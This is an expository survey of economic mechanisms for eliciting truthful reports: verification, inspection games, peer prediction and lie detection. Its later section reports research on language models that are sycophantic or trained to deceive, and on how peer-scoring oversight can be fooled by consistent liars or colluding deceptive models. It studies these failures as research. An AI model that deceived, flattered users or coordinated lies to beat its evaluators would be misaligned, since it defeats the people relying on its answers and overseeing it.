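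Sometimes the organisation discovers a lie only after awarding the prize and can impose only a limited penalty. *Optimal Allocation With Ex Post Verification And Limited Penalties* (2017) finds that, with many applicants, the organisation should shortlist everyone above a threshold and a fraction of those below it, then draw the winner at random from the shortlist. Because weaker applicants can be shortlisted, they have something to gain from an honest report.

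### Favouring one applicant

With several applicants, the organisation can save on checks by making one of them the default winner. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) calls this a *favoured-agent mechanism*. Suppose a government will build a hospital in one of two towns. Each site's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and only the town knows it. Both towns want the hospital whatever the value. The government can learn a site's value from a study that costs 12.5.

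If the government always studied the town that reported the higher value, and built there if the report was true, the towns would have no reason to lie. This policy would yield 54.2 on average after the cost of the study, compared with 50 for a coin toss and 66.7 for a government that knew both values.

A better rule makes town A the default. If town B reports less than 50, A gets the hospital without a study, whatever A has reported. If B reports more than 50, the government studies the town with the higher report and builds there if the report is true. This rule yields 58.3 on average and requires a study only half the time.

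Town B cannot gain by exaggerating, because it never wins without a study. Town A's report matters only when B has reported more than 50, and in that case A also needs a study to win. Honesty is still best for a town even if it knows what the other has reported.

The threshold is the point at which a study is just worth its cost. If B's site is worth exactly 50, the better of the two sites is worth 62.5 on average, which leaves 50 after the study. This equals the average value of A's site without a study. In general, if agent *i* is the default, has value *t* and costs *c* to check, the threshold *t*\* solves

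E[*t*] = E[max(*t*, *t*\*)] − *c*,

where E stands for the average. The government gives the prize to *i* unless another agent's value minus its own checking cost exceeds *t*\* − *c*. Ben-Porath and colleagues proved that no other mechanism does better, however many rounds of talk and checking it allows.

The best default is the agent with the highest *t*\* − *c*. Other things equal, this difference is larger when the agent's expected value is higher, its value is less uncertain or it costs more to check. Agents therefore have a reason to make themselves hard to check. If town B could raise the cost of studying its site from 12.5 to 18, it would replace A as the default. Its chance of getting the hospital would rise from 37.5 to 62.5 percent, and the government's average result would fall from 58.3 to 57.8.

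To set the threshold, the government must know how widely the values vary. Chen and colleagues find that if it knows only each site's average value, it gets the best guaranteed result by choosing the site with the highest average and checking nothing. The values might all lie close to their averages, and studies would then be wasted.

### Checking only the claims that decide the outcome

A similar rule works for votes. In Erlanson and Kleiner's *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2020), a principal such as a chief executive wants to adopt a policy if its total value, summed over board members, is positive. Each member knows their own part of the total and may want a different decision. Members can cast a plain vote, which counts for a fixed amount, or make a specific claim, which the principal discounts by the cost of checking it.

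Suppose a plain vote counts as +2 or −2 and a check costs 1. Ann claims that the policy is worth +6, which counts as +5 after subtracting the cost of a check, while Bob and Carol cast plain votes against it. The total is +1, so the policy passes. If Ann had cast a plain vote in favour, the total would have been −2, so her claim decides the outcome and the principal checks it. If Carol had voted in favour, the policy would have passed even without Ann's claim, so the principal would not need to check it. So an exaggerated claim either doesn't change the outcome or gets checked.

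Erlanson and Kleiner apply their analysis to the European Commission, which may approve a merger if its efficiencies outweigh the harm to consumers, and which requires companies to document those efficiencies. Their analysis suggests that the Commission might do better to credit companies with a fixed gain without requiring documents, give less weight to claims that are expensive to verify, and check a claim only if it would change the decision.

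Appeals can also help identify which cases to check. Kattwinkel and Knoepfle (2019) consider a decision-maker who already has some information about an applicant. Under the best rule, the decision-maker approves the applicant if this information is favourable, and otherwise rejects the applicant unless they appeal. The decision-maker checks every appeal, and loses nothing by making the original information public.

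**Imperfect tests.** The rules so far assume that a check always reveals the truth. In Ball and Kattwinkel's model, the agent makes a claim, and the principal then chooses a test based on that claim. Suppose a software seller wants to charge small firms less. The software is worth $40 to a small firm and $100 to a large one. A small firm always passes a test of whether it is small, and a large firm passes with probability *λ*. A firm that fails cannot buy the software but pays no fine.

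If small firms pay $40, a large firm that claims to be small saves $60 with probability *λ*. The seller can therefore charge an honest large firm at most 100 − 60*λ* dollars. This is $85 if large firms pass as small a quarter of the time, and $100 if they never do. If both kinds of firm are equally common, the seller earns more by serving both as long as *λ* is below two-thirds. If *λ* is higher, it would sell only to large firms at $100.

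Ball and Kattwinkel found that, as tests improve, the most profitable mechanism changes continuously from the one used without verification to one in which the seller captures the entire gain from trade. They also showed when each claim has a single test that is best at screening out every other type. Without such a test, the seller may have to choose between a test that stops some impostors and a test that stops others.

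### The inspector's commitment problem

All these mechanisms make honesty the best choice, so the inspector knows that a check will confirm the report. Once the reports are in, the inspector would rather skip the check and save its cost. But if agents expect the inspector to skip checks, they lie, and checking becomes worthwhile again.

A small game shows where this leads. An agent gains 10 from an undetected lie, at the buyer's expense. An inspection costs the buyer 1 and always exposes a lie, in which case the agent gives up the gain and pays a fine of 40 to the state. The agent's payoff comes first in each cell, followed by the buyer's:

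| | Buyer inspects | Buyer does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tells the truth | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent lies | −40, −1 | 10, −10 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the agent is always honest, the buyer stops inspecting, but then the agent lies and the buyer starts inspecting again. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random. Let *x* be the chance of a lie and *y* the chance of an inspection. The agent is indifferent between lying and honesty when 10(1 − *y*) − 40*y* = 0, so the buyer inspects 20 percent of the time (*y* = 0.2). The buyer expects to lose 10*x* without an inspection and 1 with one. These losses are equal when *x* = 0.1, so the agent lies 10 percent of the time and the buyer loses 1 on average.

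A buyer who could commit to inspecting slightly more than 20 percent of reports would face no lies and lose only about 0.2. Without commitment, the buyer loses five times as much. As with the judge who investigates suspects, a higher fine does not reduce lying. With a fine of 120, the buyer inspects only 7.7 percent of reports, and the agent still lies 10 percent of the time. Halving the cost of an inspection halves the rate of lying.

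The result changes if the buyer keeps the fine. Exposing a lie then brings the buyer 50 instead of 10, so the buyer is willing to inspect even if only 2 percent of reports are false. The agent lies 2 percent of the time, and the buyer's average loss falls to 0.2, about the same as with commitment. But a buyer who profits from fines has a reason to find fault with honest reports.

A government can create a similar incentive by delegating tax audits to a manager whose pay depends only on publicly observable totals. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, show that this arrangement can achieve the full-commitment result. The government could not achieve the same result by keeping control of the audits and committing itself to those totals.

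Refunds make commitment harder still. A collector that uses Border and Sobel's plan must pay for an audit it expects to confirm the report, and then give the money back. Villagers might never believe brigands who promised this. If the brigands can commit to auditing but not to leaving anything behind afterwards, they can do no better than a plan without random audits, and in the example their revenue falls from 1.1 to 1. Border and Sobel suggest that the brigands might swear an oath by a vindictive god or set up a bureaucracy to carry out the plan.

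In the evidence games discussed earlier, a judge often did not need commitment because the agents supplied the proof. Erlanson and Kleiner point out that this result does not hold when verification is costly.

The problem is less severe when the inspector can tell from the reports that someone has lied. Meir and colleagues describe a teacher who knows exactly how many students earned each score, but not which students. If more students claim a score than earned it, she checks everyone who claims the highest such score. In the only equilibrium, all students are honest and she checks nobody. She never has to check a class she believes is honest. However, few inspectors know exactly how many people would make each report if everyone were honest.

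### When the listener decides whether to pay for a check

The same problem arises when there are no fines and the listener just wants to know the truth. In *Cheap talk and Lie detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022), the speaker always wants the listener's estimate to be as high as possible, so without checks, the speaker's claims convey nothing. After hearing a claim, the listener can pay to learn whether it is true. Checking a false claim shows that it is false but not what the truth is.

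In one of their examples, the truth is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the listener loses the square of any error, and a check costs 25/288, or about 0.087. One equilibrium looks like this:

| Truth | Claim | Estimate without a check | Estimate after a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | "at least 0.5" | 0.54 | 0.125 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | "between 0.25 and 0.5" | 0.375 | – |
| 0.5 to 1 | "at least 0.5" | 0.54 | 0.75 |

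A third of the high claims are lies, so a check is worth exactly its cost. If the speaker doesn't mind risk, the listener checks 40 percent of the high claims. A speaker at the bottom then gets an average estimate of 0.375 by lying, the same as from making the middle claim. The listener never checks the middle claim because the remaining uncertainty is too small to justify the cost.

Some lying is necessary here, because the listener would not pay to check claims that were always true. Checking still benefits the listener, whose average loss, including the cost of checks, falls from 0.083 without any checks to 0.078. What the checks reveal is worth only what they cost, so the gain comes from speakers in the middle, who do not exaggerate because they might be mistaken for the liars at the bottom. Sadakane and Tam found the same for the equilibrium that is best for the listener.

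Checks are not credible if the listener already thinks too highly of the speaker, because too few of the high claims are then lies to justify the cost of checking. With a checking cost of *c*, an equilibrium with checks exists only if *c* is below 1/4 and the average true value is below 1/2 + √(1/4 − *c*). At a cost of 0.09, for example, the average must be below 0.9.

The best policy changes when the inspector can commit to it in advance. In a model by Levkun (2021) with only two possible truths, a separate fact-checker can make this commitment by announcing its policy. The fact-checker should check every claim if the cost of checking is low enough, and otherwise check none.

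A more informative check can make the listener worse off. If a check reveals the exact truth, a speaker at 0.4 who is caught exaggerating gets an estimate of 0.4, so lying carries no risk. If the check shows only that the claim is false, the listener assumes the speaker is one of the liars at the bottom and estimates 0.125. Sadakane and Tam conclude that, at the same cost per check, the listener does better by learning only whether the claim is true. They see this as an argument for fact-checkers to give verdicts on politicians' statements instead of explaining the underlying issues. The argument depends on there being no other penalty for lying. Townsend's lender can punish a dishonest borrower directly, so it loses nothing by learning the exact profit.

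## Checking agents' reports against one another

When nobody can inspect the facts, a designer can still check agents' reports against one another if the agents' information is correlated. For example, if two radar firms buy parts from the same suppliers, a high cost at one makes a high cost at the other more likely. A firm that lies about its cost will then often contradict the other's report.

### Side bets on another firm's report

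Suppose a buyer orders ten radar units from each of two firms. Each firm's unit cost is equally likely to be $6 million or $10 million, and the two firms' costs match 80 percent of the time. Each firm knows only its own cost. The buyer pays the reported cost with no margin, so a low-cost firm gains $40 million by claiming that its unit cost is $10 million.

To prevent this, the buyer attaches a side bet to every report of $10 million. The firm receives $15 million if the other firm also reports $10 million, and pays $60 million if the other reports $6 million. If the other firm is honest, the bet's average value in millions of dollars is:

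- for a firm whose cost really is high, 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 60 = 0
- for a low-cost firm that claims a high cost, 0.2 × 15 − 0.8 × 60 = −45.

A firm that lies gains 40 but loses 45, so honesty is the better choice. The buyer gets all the units at cost, whereas under the menu of contracts described earlier, a low-cost firm kept $20 million of profit and the buyer ordered fewer units when costs were high.

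Crémer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, used bets of this kind to show when a seller can earn as much as if it knew every bidder's value. Fu, Haghpanah and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling*, describe the construction. The seller first runs a second-price auction, in which truthful bidding is best. It then calculates the expected gain for a bidder with each possible value. Finally, it adds a bet that costs each bidder exactly that gain on average. Each bidder's bet depends only on the other bids, so no bidder can influence their own bet.

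Suppose two bidders each value an object at $70 or $100, both equally likely, and their values match 80 percent of the time. A high-value bidder gains $30 when the rival's value is low, or $6 on average, and a low-value bidder gains nothing. The seller makes each bidder accept a bet that pays them $2 if the rival bids $70 and costs them $8 if the rival bids $100. On average, the bet is worth nothing to a low-value bidder and costs a high-value bidder $6. The seller's average revenue rises from $82 to $88, which equals the winner's average value for the object.

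The bets work because different types have different beliefs about the other reports. In both examples, one type assigns probabilities (0.8, 0.2) to the other agent's two possible reports, and the other type assigns (0.2, 0.8). The auction's *rank condition* requires these lists to be linearly independent, meaning no type's list is a weighted sum of the others'. If the two firms' costs were unrelated, both lists would be (0.5, 0.5), and every bet would be worth the same to both types.

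A weaker condition is enough when the bet can depend on the agent's own report, as in the radar example. It only requires that no type's list of beliefs be a weighted sum of the other types' lists with no negative weights. A third type with beliefs (0.5, 0.5) would violate even this condition, because its list is the average of the other two. A bet that costs this type nothing on average cannot have a positive average cost for both of the others, so it cannot discourage both from imitating this type.

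### What the bets require

When the firms' costs are only weakly correlated, the bets must be very large. If the costs matched only 55 percent of the time, the buyer would have to pay at least $180 million for a matching report and charge $220 million for a conflicting one. At 51 percent, the figures would be $980 million and $1,020 million, for a contract worth at most $100 million.

Firms may also be unable or unwilling to take the bets. If a firm can lose no more than $20 million, the largest fair bet pays $5 million for a match. That bet costs a liar $15 million on average, which is too little to deter a lie worth $40 million. An honest high-cost firm that can cover larger losses still faces a one-in-five chance of losing $60 million on a contract that earns it no profit, so it would refuse or demand compensation if it dislikes risk. Amarante (2003), in *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard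 Auctions*, credits an earlier paper by Robert with proving that the auction result fails if bidders are risk-averse or have limited liability.

The buyer must also know the correlation precisely. If it designs the bet for a match rate of 80 percent and the true rate is 70 percent, an honest high-cost firm loses $7.5 million on average, while a low-cost firm gains $2.5 million by lying. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon, 2018) shows that suitable bets still exist if the designer's uncertainty about the agents' beliefs is small enough, but not if it is large. Fu and colleagues found a partial remedy for a seller who knows the true distribution is one of several candidates. The seller can make the bets depend on a sample from the true distribution as well as on the other bids. One sample is enough when the candidates are linearly independent, even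 if identifying the correct one would take many.

Even precise knowledge of a firm's beliefs may not reveal its costs, because the firm might hold the same beliefs about the other firm whether its own costs are low or high. No bet can then distinguish the two cases. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, argue that whether such bets almost always work depends on how one models the possible beliefs.

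Someone also has to take the other side of the first firm's bet, and the second firm is a poor choice. If it collected what the first firm lost, a high-cost second firm could report $6 million to make an honest first firm look like a liar. It would lose $40 million on its own contract but collect $60 million four times in five. In *Individually Rational, Balanced-Budget Bayesian Mechanisms and the Informed Principal Problem*, Kosenok and Severinov (2002) show that a group of three or more agents can usually keep the money among themselves without creating such incentives.

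### Paying raters for agreement

*Peer prediction* applies the same idea to opinions and observations. Suppose two raters examine an item that is equally likely to be good or bad, and each sees its quality correctly with probability 0.8. Nobody will ever learn the true quality, so the organiser pays each rater 1 if their reports agree. If both report honestly, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, with probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. A rater who reports the opposite of what they saw agrees with an honest one with probability 0.32, so honesty is an equilibrium.

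But if both raters always say "high", each earns 1 every time without looking at the item. This is also an equilibrium, because a rater who started reporting honestly would match the other only half the time. Economists call such an equilibrium *uninformative*.

Paying raters for agreement can make honesty unstable. If 90 percent of items are good, a rater who gets a bad impression of one should still expect an honest partner to say "high" 62 percent of the time, so the rater earns more on average by saying "high" too.

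Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a remedy in 2005. The organiser uses each rater's report to forecast what the other rater will say, and pays the first rater according to the forecast's accuracy. In the example, a report of "low" implies a 38 percent chance that the other rater also says "low", while "high" implies only 22 percent. If the payment is 1 minus the squared error of this forecast, a rater who sees a bad item can expect to earn 0.763 by being honest and 0.735 by lying.

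Forecast payments of this kind are called *scoring rules*. They are easier to design than Crémer and McLean's bets, but according to *Elicitability* (2025), they give the designer little control over how much each type earns on average. The 2005 method also requires the organiser to know how common good items are and how accurate the raters are. It restores honesty as an equilibrium but does not eliminate the uninformative equilibrium. If both raters always say "high", each earns 0.953, compared with an average of 0.813 if both are honest.

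**The Bayesian truth serum.** Drazen Prelec's 2004 method does not require the organiser to know these probabilities. Each rater gives an answer and predicts how the whole group will answer. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, explain that an answer earns a high score if it is more common than the raters predicted. The score for answer *k* is

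log(*x*<sub>*k*</sub> / *y*<sub>*k*</sub>),

where *x*<sub>*k*</sub> is the share of raters who gave that answer and *y*<sub>*k*</sub> is the geometric mean of their predictions for that share. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose a large group rates the item in the first example. Raters who think the item is good expect 68 percent of the group to say "high", and those who think it is bad expect 32 percent. If the item is good, 80 percent say "high", but the mean prediction is only 58.5 percent, so "high" scores 0.31 and "low" scores −0.62. A rater who thinks the item is good could be wrong, but expects to score 0.13 by saying so and −0.43 by lying. Honesty is best because raters treat their own impression as evidence that others share it, and so expect the group to underestimate how common it is.

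If everyone says "high" and predicts that everyone will, the answer is exactly as common as predicted and scores zero. But if the two scores have equal weight, the group's total is always zero, so honest raters earn no more on average than unanimous ones. The method also requires a large group whose members start with the same beliefs about how answers are likely to be distributed.

**Several items.** Another remedy is to compare raters across many items. The organiser can pay for agreement on the same item and subtract the rate of agreement on different items:

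| What the two raters do | Agreement on the same item | After subtracting agreement on different items |
|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| One is honest, the other reverses | 0.32 | −0.18 |
| Both reverse | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Both always say "high" | 1 | 0 |
| Both follow the same irrelevant cue | 1 | 0.5 |

Always saying "high" now earns nothing, because the raters agree just as often when they are describing different items.

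A mechanism by Yuqing Kong makes honesty at least as good as any other strategy, whatever the other raters do. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The organiser tabulates how often two raters give each pair of answers and calculates the table's determinant. For honest raters in the example, this is 0.34 × 0.34 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.09 on average. The determinant is zero if either rater always gives the same answer. The organiser divides the items into two batches and pays in proportion to the product of the two batches' determinants.

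This requires at least four items when there are two possible answers. The items must be similar, each rater must use the same strategy for all of them, and the raters' errors must be independent. A rater who reverses every answer gets the same reward as an honest one, because the reversal changes the sign of both determinants and leaves their product the same.

### When agents agree on a story

Collusion is the main weakness of these methods. Suppose half of all restaurants have names beginning with a letter from A to M, and two raters agree to say "high" for exactly those. They always agree about the same restaurant but agree about different ones only half the time. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives them a score of 0.5, almost three times that of honest raters. Kong's determinant also rises, from 0.09 to 0.25. The methods assume that raters rely only on their own observations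 of quality, but these raters rely on the restaurant's name.

Raters who can communicate privately don't even need a cue to coordinate their answers, because they can toss a coin for each item and both report the result. If their payment depends only on their reports, they earn the same for invented answers as for identical honest ones.

The radar firms have the same opportunity. If both always claim a unit cost of $10 million, each wins its $15 million side bet, and a low-cost firm also collects $40 million too much for its units. Neither firm gains by becoming honest alone. The side bets therefore make both honesty and joint lying stable.

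An organiser can make collusion harder by keeping raters apart and not telling them whose reports it will compare. But raters can settle on "always say high" without speaking to one another. Comparing some reports with a trusted rater's helps, although an organiser that pays raters simply for agreeing may need to do this often. In the example, a rater whose partner always says "high" gains by becoming honest only if at least 74 percent of comparisons are with a trusted rater. The organiser can instead check reports against a record kept by someone with no reason to join the lie, such as an employer's report of wages.

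### Asking the same agent twice

Police often question a suspect more than once and look for contradictions. A second interview would reveal nothing new if liars remembered everything they had said. In *Communication with Forgetful Liars*, Jehiel (2019) assumes that truth-tellers remember their first statement because they remember the event, while liars forget what they made up and know only which lies suspects tell in general.

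Suppose a suspect's degree of innocence is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, all equally likely. The suspect wants the investigator's estimate to be as high as possible, and the investigator treats contradictory statements as a sign of complete guilt. In one equilibrium, suspects at 0 and 0.25 claim complete innocence in both interviews. The investigator cannot distinguish them from completely innocent suspects, so the estimate after this claim is (0 + 0.25 + 1)/3, or about 0.42. Suspects at 0.5 and 0.75 do better by telling the truth.

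A suspect who told a lie other than the usual one in the first interview, such as 0.75, would later assume they had told the usual one and contradict themselves. The liars therefore all tell the same lie, and the investigator never catches them.

Jehiel showed that when suspects want the investigator's estimate of their innocence to be as high as possible and do not randomise, the investigator learns almost the whole truth as the possible degrees of innocence become more finely spaced. With 101 evenly spaced degrees instead of five, only suspects with the 13 lowest degrees of innocence lie in the corresponding equilibrium.

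This result depends on what liars know about their own habits. If they can work out which lie they would have told in their particular situation, some equilibria reveal much less. When a story has two details, asking about them in random order and then choosing at random which question to repeat works almost as well as the basic model, but always repeating the same question allows less informative equilibria. A liar can also avoid the problem of forgetting the story by writing it down.

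An AI system can answer the same question many times without remembering its earlier answers. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) uses this to score a system against reruns of itself. For yes-or-no questions, the evaluator runs the system twice on one question. If the answers differ, the score is −1. If they match, the evaluator runs the system on randomly chosen new questions until that answer appears again, and the score is the number of extra runs minus 1.

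The two answers match 68 percent of the time, and the search then takes two runs on average, so the expected score is 0.68 × 1 − 0.32 × 1 = 0.36. A system that always says "yes" finds a match on the first new question and scores zero. Robertson proved that a system cannot raise its expected score by distorting its original answers. The system must behave the same way on every run, and there is no limit on how many runs the search can take.

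However, reversing every answer also scores 0.36. Jehiel's forgetful suspect may contradict an earlier lie, but separate runs can tell the same lie just by following the same policy. The method therefore rewards informative answers but cannot expose a consistent liar.

### Learning agents and language models

Researchers first applied peer prediction to agents that learn by playing against copies of themselves. *Truthful Self-Play* (Ohsawa, 2023), first released in 2021, rewarded each agent according to how well its messages predicted what the others did. These rewards added up to zero across the group, so they changed each agent's incentives but not the group's total reward. In predator-prey, traffic and StarCraft tasks with up to 20 agents, the method outperformed earlier ones.

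More recent work uses peer prediction to train language models without using correct answers. Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian truth serum to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of models to adapt their answers to what a user seems to believe. They had a model with 3 billion parameters produce 64 answers to each true-or-false question, each with a prediction of how often people would say "true", and scored the answers against one another. After training, a user's stated opinion changed the model's answer 4 percent of the time, down from 23 percent, and accuracy under this pressure rose from 80 to 93 percent.

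Only one of the other four models tested became significantly less sycophantic on these questions, and only with one of two prompts. Training the original model on examples with known answers reduced the changes to 1 percent and used about one-eightieth of the computation. The truth serum is therefore useful mainly where correct answers are scarce.

The uninformative equilibrium also appeared in practice. When Mytsyk and colleagues removed the reward for accurate predictions, the model began giving the same answer to every question. But rewarding only the predictions also reduced sycophancy, which their theory does not explain because that reward does not depend on the answer.

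Chen and colleagues applied Kong's determinant payments to three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, that judged whether another model's answers were correct. After ten rounds of updates, their majority vote was right 70.7 percent of the time on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 60.0 percent for the best alternative method. The best individual model had scored 62.7 percent before the updates, so the gain over it was smaller. The experiment measured accuracy and did not test models that had a reason to lie.

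Peer comparison can also identify unreliable answers without training. In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) asked a language model whether two texts came from the same source instead of which was better. They tested this on ten translation, summarization and peer-review datasets, using some agents that worked faithfully and others that distorted the content or made little effort. On nine datasets, a pair of faithful texts scored higher than a mixed pair 70 to 77 percent of the time. For peer reviews, the figure was only 54 percent, where chance is 50 percent.

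On one dataset, Robertson and Koyejo also changed the texts superficially, such as by altering capital letters or inserting repeated patterns. The same-source question still gave 71 to 76 percent, while a model that judged quality with access to the source gave 54 to 67 percent. They did not test agents that deliberately pad their texts with useless details from the source. Such details could raise the score by making two texts overlap more, much like the irrelevant cue shared by the restaurant raters.

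Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used a small "expert" model to score larger ones. The expert estimates the probability of one model's answer, first on its own and then given a second model's answer. The second model's score is the increase in the natural logarithm of this probability. If its answer doubles the probability, it scores about 0.69.

In one experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters was first trained on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. It was then trained on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring one in each. The model regained most of its lost accuracy, although the expert used in scoring had only 135 million parameters. Having a model with 7 billion parameters judge the answers directly worked less well. A weak expert can be effective because it cannot solve the problems itself and so relies more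 on the answer it sees.

The method is unreliable on some subjects. Across topics within a field, the correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. In theory, honesty is an equilibrium if all the models share prior beliefs, and an approximate equilibrium if their priors differ but the group is large and varied.

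Qiu and colleagues also varied the number of deceptive models in a group of four. With an expert of 7 billion parameters, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest models, but two or three deceivers scored better. With an expert of 360 million parameters, the honest models still scored better when there were two deceivers, and results were mixed when there were three. The models answered separately in these tests, and deceivers that could exchange messages might coordinate more effectively.

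## What lie detection does when lying carries no penalty

A shopper who detects a salesman's lie can decline to buy but usually cannot fine him. When lying carries no penalty and risks no future trade, a listener who learns that a message is false can only change their own decision. In some theoretical models of this situation, better detection leads speakers to lie more, while in others even a poor detector can keep every speaker honest.

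### A seller who compensates for detection

Suppose a seller has 300 machines, of which 100 are good and 200 are bad. The seller wants to sell them all. The buyer wants only good machines and buys one if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, analyze situations of this kind, which unfold in four steps:

1. The seller commits to a labelling rule, which states how often it will label good and bad machines "good". The buyer knows the rule.
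2. The seller learns whether a machine is good or bad and labels it according to the rule.
3. If the label is false, a detector flags it with probability *q*. The detector never flags a true label.
4. The buyer sees the label and any flag, and decides whether to buy.

Each machine has a 1/3 chance of being good, and the buyer will buy only if that chance is at least 1/2, so without labels the buyer would buy nothing. An honest seller would sell 100 machines. Without a detector, the seller does better by labelling all the good machines and half the bad ones "good". Half of the 200 machines labelled "good" are then actually good, which is just enough to make buying worthwhile.

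Suppose the detector catches a quarter of all lies. If the seller kept the same rule, 100 good machines and only 75 bad ones would carry an unflagged "good" label, and the buyer would be more than willing to buy. The seller can therefore label 133 bad machines "good". The detector exposes 33 of them, and 100 get through as before. If the detector catches half of all lies, the seller labels all 200 bad machines "good", and 100 still get through.

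| Detection probability | Bad machines labelled "good" | Good machines labelled "bad" | Machines sold | Buyer's decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 200 | 67% |
| 0.25 | 67% | 0% | 200 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 200 | 67% |
| 0.75 | 93% | 53% | 160 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 96% | 81% | 127 | 91% |

Up to a detection probability of 0.5, the detector changes how often the seller lies but not what either side gains. The buyer would make the right decision just as often by never buying.

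At detection rates above 0.5, the seller runs out of bad machines to mislabel. At 0.75, labelling every machine "good" would sell only 150, but the seller can sell 160 by also labelling some good machines "bad". If the detector flags one of these labels, the buyer learns that the machine is good and buys it. If it doesn't, the machine looks the same as the few bad ones that the seller labels truthfully, which never trigger the detector. The seller makes this unflagged group half good and half bad, so the buyer is just willing to buy these machines too.

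With a prior of *µ* and a threshold of *t*, the detector begins to help the buyer only when *q* exceeds

1 − *µ*(1 − *t*) / (*t*(1 − *µ*)).

If only a tenth of the machines were good, the threshold would be 89 percent. A buyer should pay for better detection only if the improvement takes it past the threshold.

### What happens when commitment is weaker

A seller with a bad machine would always like to label it "good", so the rule works only if something binds the seller to it. Min and Ederer also consider a commitment that binds with some probability. When it does not bind, the seller can choose either label, and the buyer cannot tell whether the commitment was binding.

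Suppose the commitment binds one-third of the time. Even if the seller commits to complete honesty, it labels two-thirds of the bad machines, or 133, "good". If the detector catches less than a quarter of lies, more than 100 of these labels go undetected, and the buyer ignores unflagged labels. The seller can then persuade the buyer only by labeling good machines "bad" and having the detector expose the lie. As the detection probability approaches 25 percent, the buyer makes the right decision up to 75 percent of the time.

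Once the detection probability reaches 25 percent, an unflagged "good" label becomes just credible enough for the buyer to act on. The share of right decisions then falls back to 67 percent and stays there until the detection probability passes 50 percent. A better detector can therefore hurt the buyer by making a dishonest seller more believable. Above 50 percent, a seller with this little commitment labels everything "good". A seller labels good machines "bad" in that range only if its commitment binds at least 93 percent of the time.

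Min and Ederer offer their model as an explanation for why politicians lie more when fact-checkers watch them more closely. The explanation requires voters to know how often a politician lies and to adjust their trust precisely, and it requires some, though not complete, commitment from the politician. When the listener can choose among several actions, a weak detector leaves the speaker's payoff unchanged only if the listener's initial opinion is sufficiently low or high. If the opinion is in between, any detection lowers the speaker's payoff.

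### Detecting lies, confirming truths and observing the facts

In Min and Ederer's model, the buyer and the seller each get the same payoff whether the detector sometimes flags false labels or sometimes confirms true ones. A detector that confirms true labels reverses the seller's best labeling rule, however. When confirmation is rare, the seller labels every good machine "bad", along with as many bad machines as it can while the buyer is still willing to buy machines labeled "bad" without a confirmation.

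A different device sometimes reveals a machine's quality, whatever its label. The seller cannot influence this device by changing the labels, so the seller mislabels half the bad machines, as it would without the device. If the device works a quarter of the time, the buyer is right 75 percent of the time and the seller sells 175 machines. A lie detector that works equally often does not help the buyer. Sadakane and Tam found that lie detection is the better of the two for a listener who pays for each check when the speaker cannot commit.

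False alarms hurt the seller without necessarily helping the buyer. Suppose the detector catches 25 percent of lies and flags 5 percent of true labels. The buyer now rejects five of the 100 good machines, and the seller has to sell five fewer bad ones to remain credible. Sales fall from 200 machines to 190, and the buyer is no better off.

The seller can also avoid the detector with a vague label. If it is allowed to write "good or bad", it can put that label on all the good machines and half the bad ones, and label the rest "bad". None of these labels is false, so even a perfect detector flags nothing, and the seller again sells 200 machines. This is a case of displacement, in which a speaker replaces checkable lies with misleading statements that others cannot check.

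Detection is also useless when there are three or more possible qualities. A seller who wants to pass off fair machines as good ones can label both "poor". Both labels are false, so the detector flags them equally often, and the buyer cannot use the flags to tell fair machines from good ones.

### How a weak detector can support full honesty

Speakers are easier to keep honest when they share some of the listener's interests. *Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019) adds a lie detector to a model like Crawford and Sobel's. The truth is again a number between 0 and 1, and the speaker wants the listener to take an action higher than the truth by *b*. The speaker cannot commit in advance to a rule for what to say. When a claim is false, the listener learns that it is false with probability *q*, but does not learn the truth.

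With a bias of 0.12 and no detector, the speaker can reveal at most whether the truth is above or below 0.26. With a detector, full honesty is an equilibrium for any detection probability between about 6 and 97 percent. The listener believes every unflagged claim and responds to a flagged one with an extreme action, choosing 1 if the claim was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. When the detection probability is above about 94 percent, honesty requires a cutoff below 0.5, such as 0.24.

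Suppose a speaker's true number is 0.38, but the speaker would like an action of 0.5. Telling the truth leads to an action of 0.38, which gives the speaker a loss of 0.12², or 0.0144. Claiming 0.5 leads to no loss if the listener believes it, but a loss of 0.25 if the detector exposes it. At a detection probability of 10 percent, the average loss from lying is 0.025, so honesty is better. At 5 percent, it is only 0.0125, so the speaker lies.

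Balbuzanov compares the listener to a lawyer choosing witnesses. The lawyer might keep a witness off the stand after catching her overstating what she knows, but call one who pretends to know little.

A very good detector can undermine honesty because some speakers may want to be caught. A speaker whose true state is 0.88 would like an action of 1 and can get it by claiming 0.1 and being exposed. If the detector catches the lie 99 percent of the time, the speaker's expected loss from lying is 0.0081, less than the 0.0144 loss from honesty.

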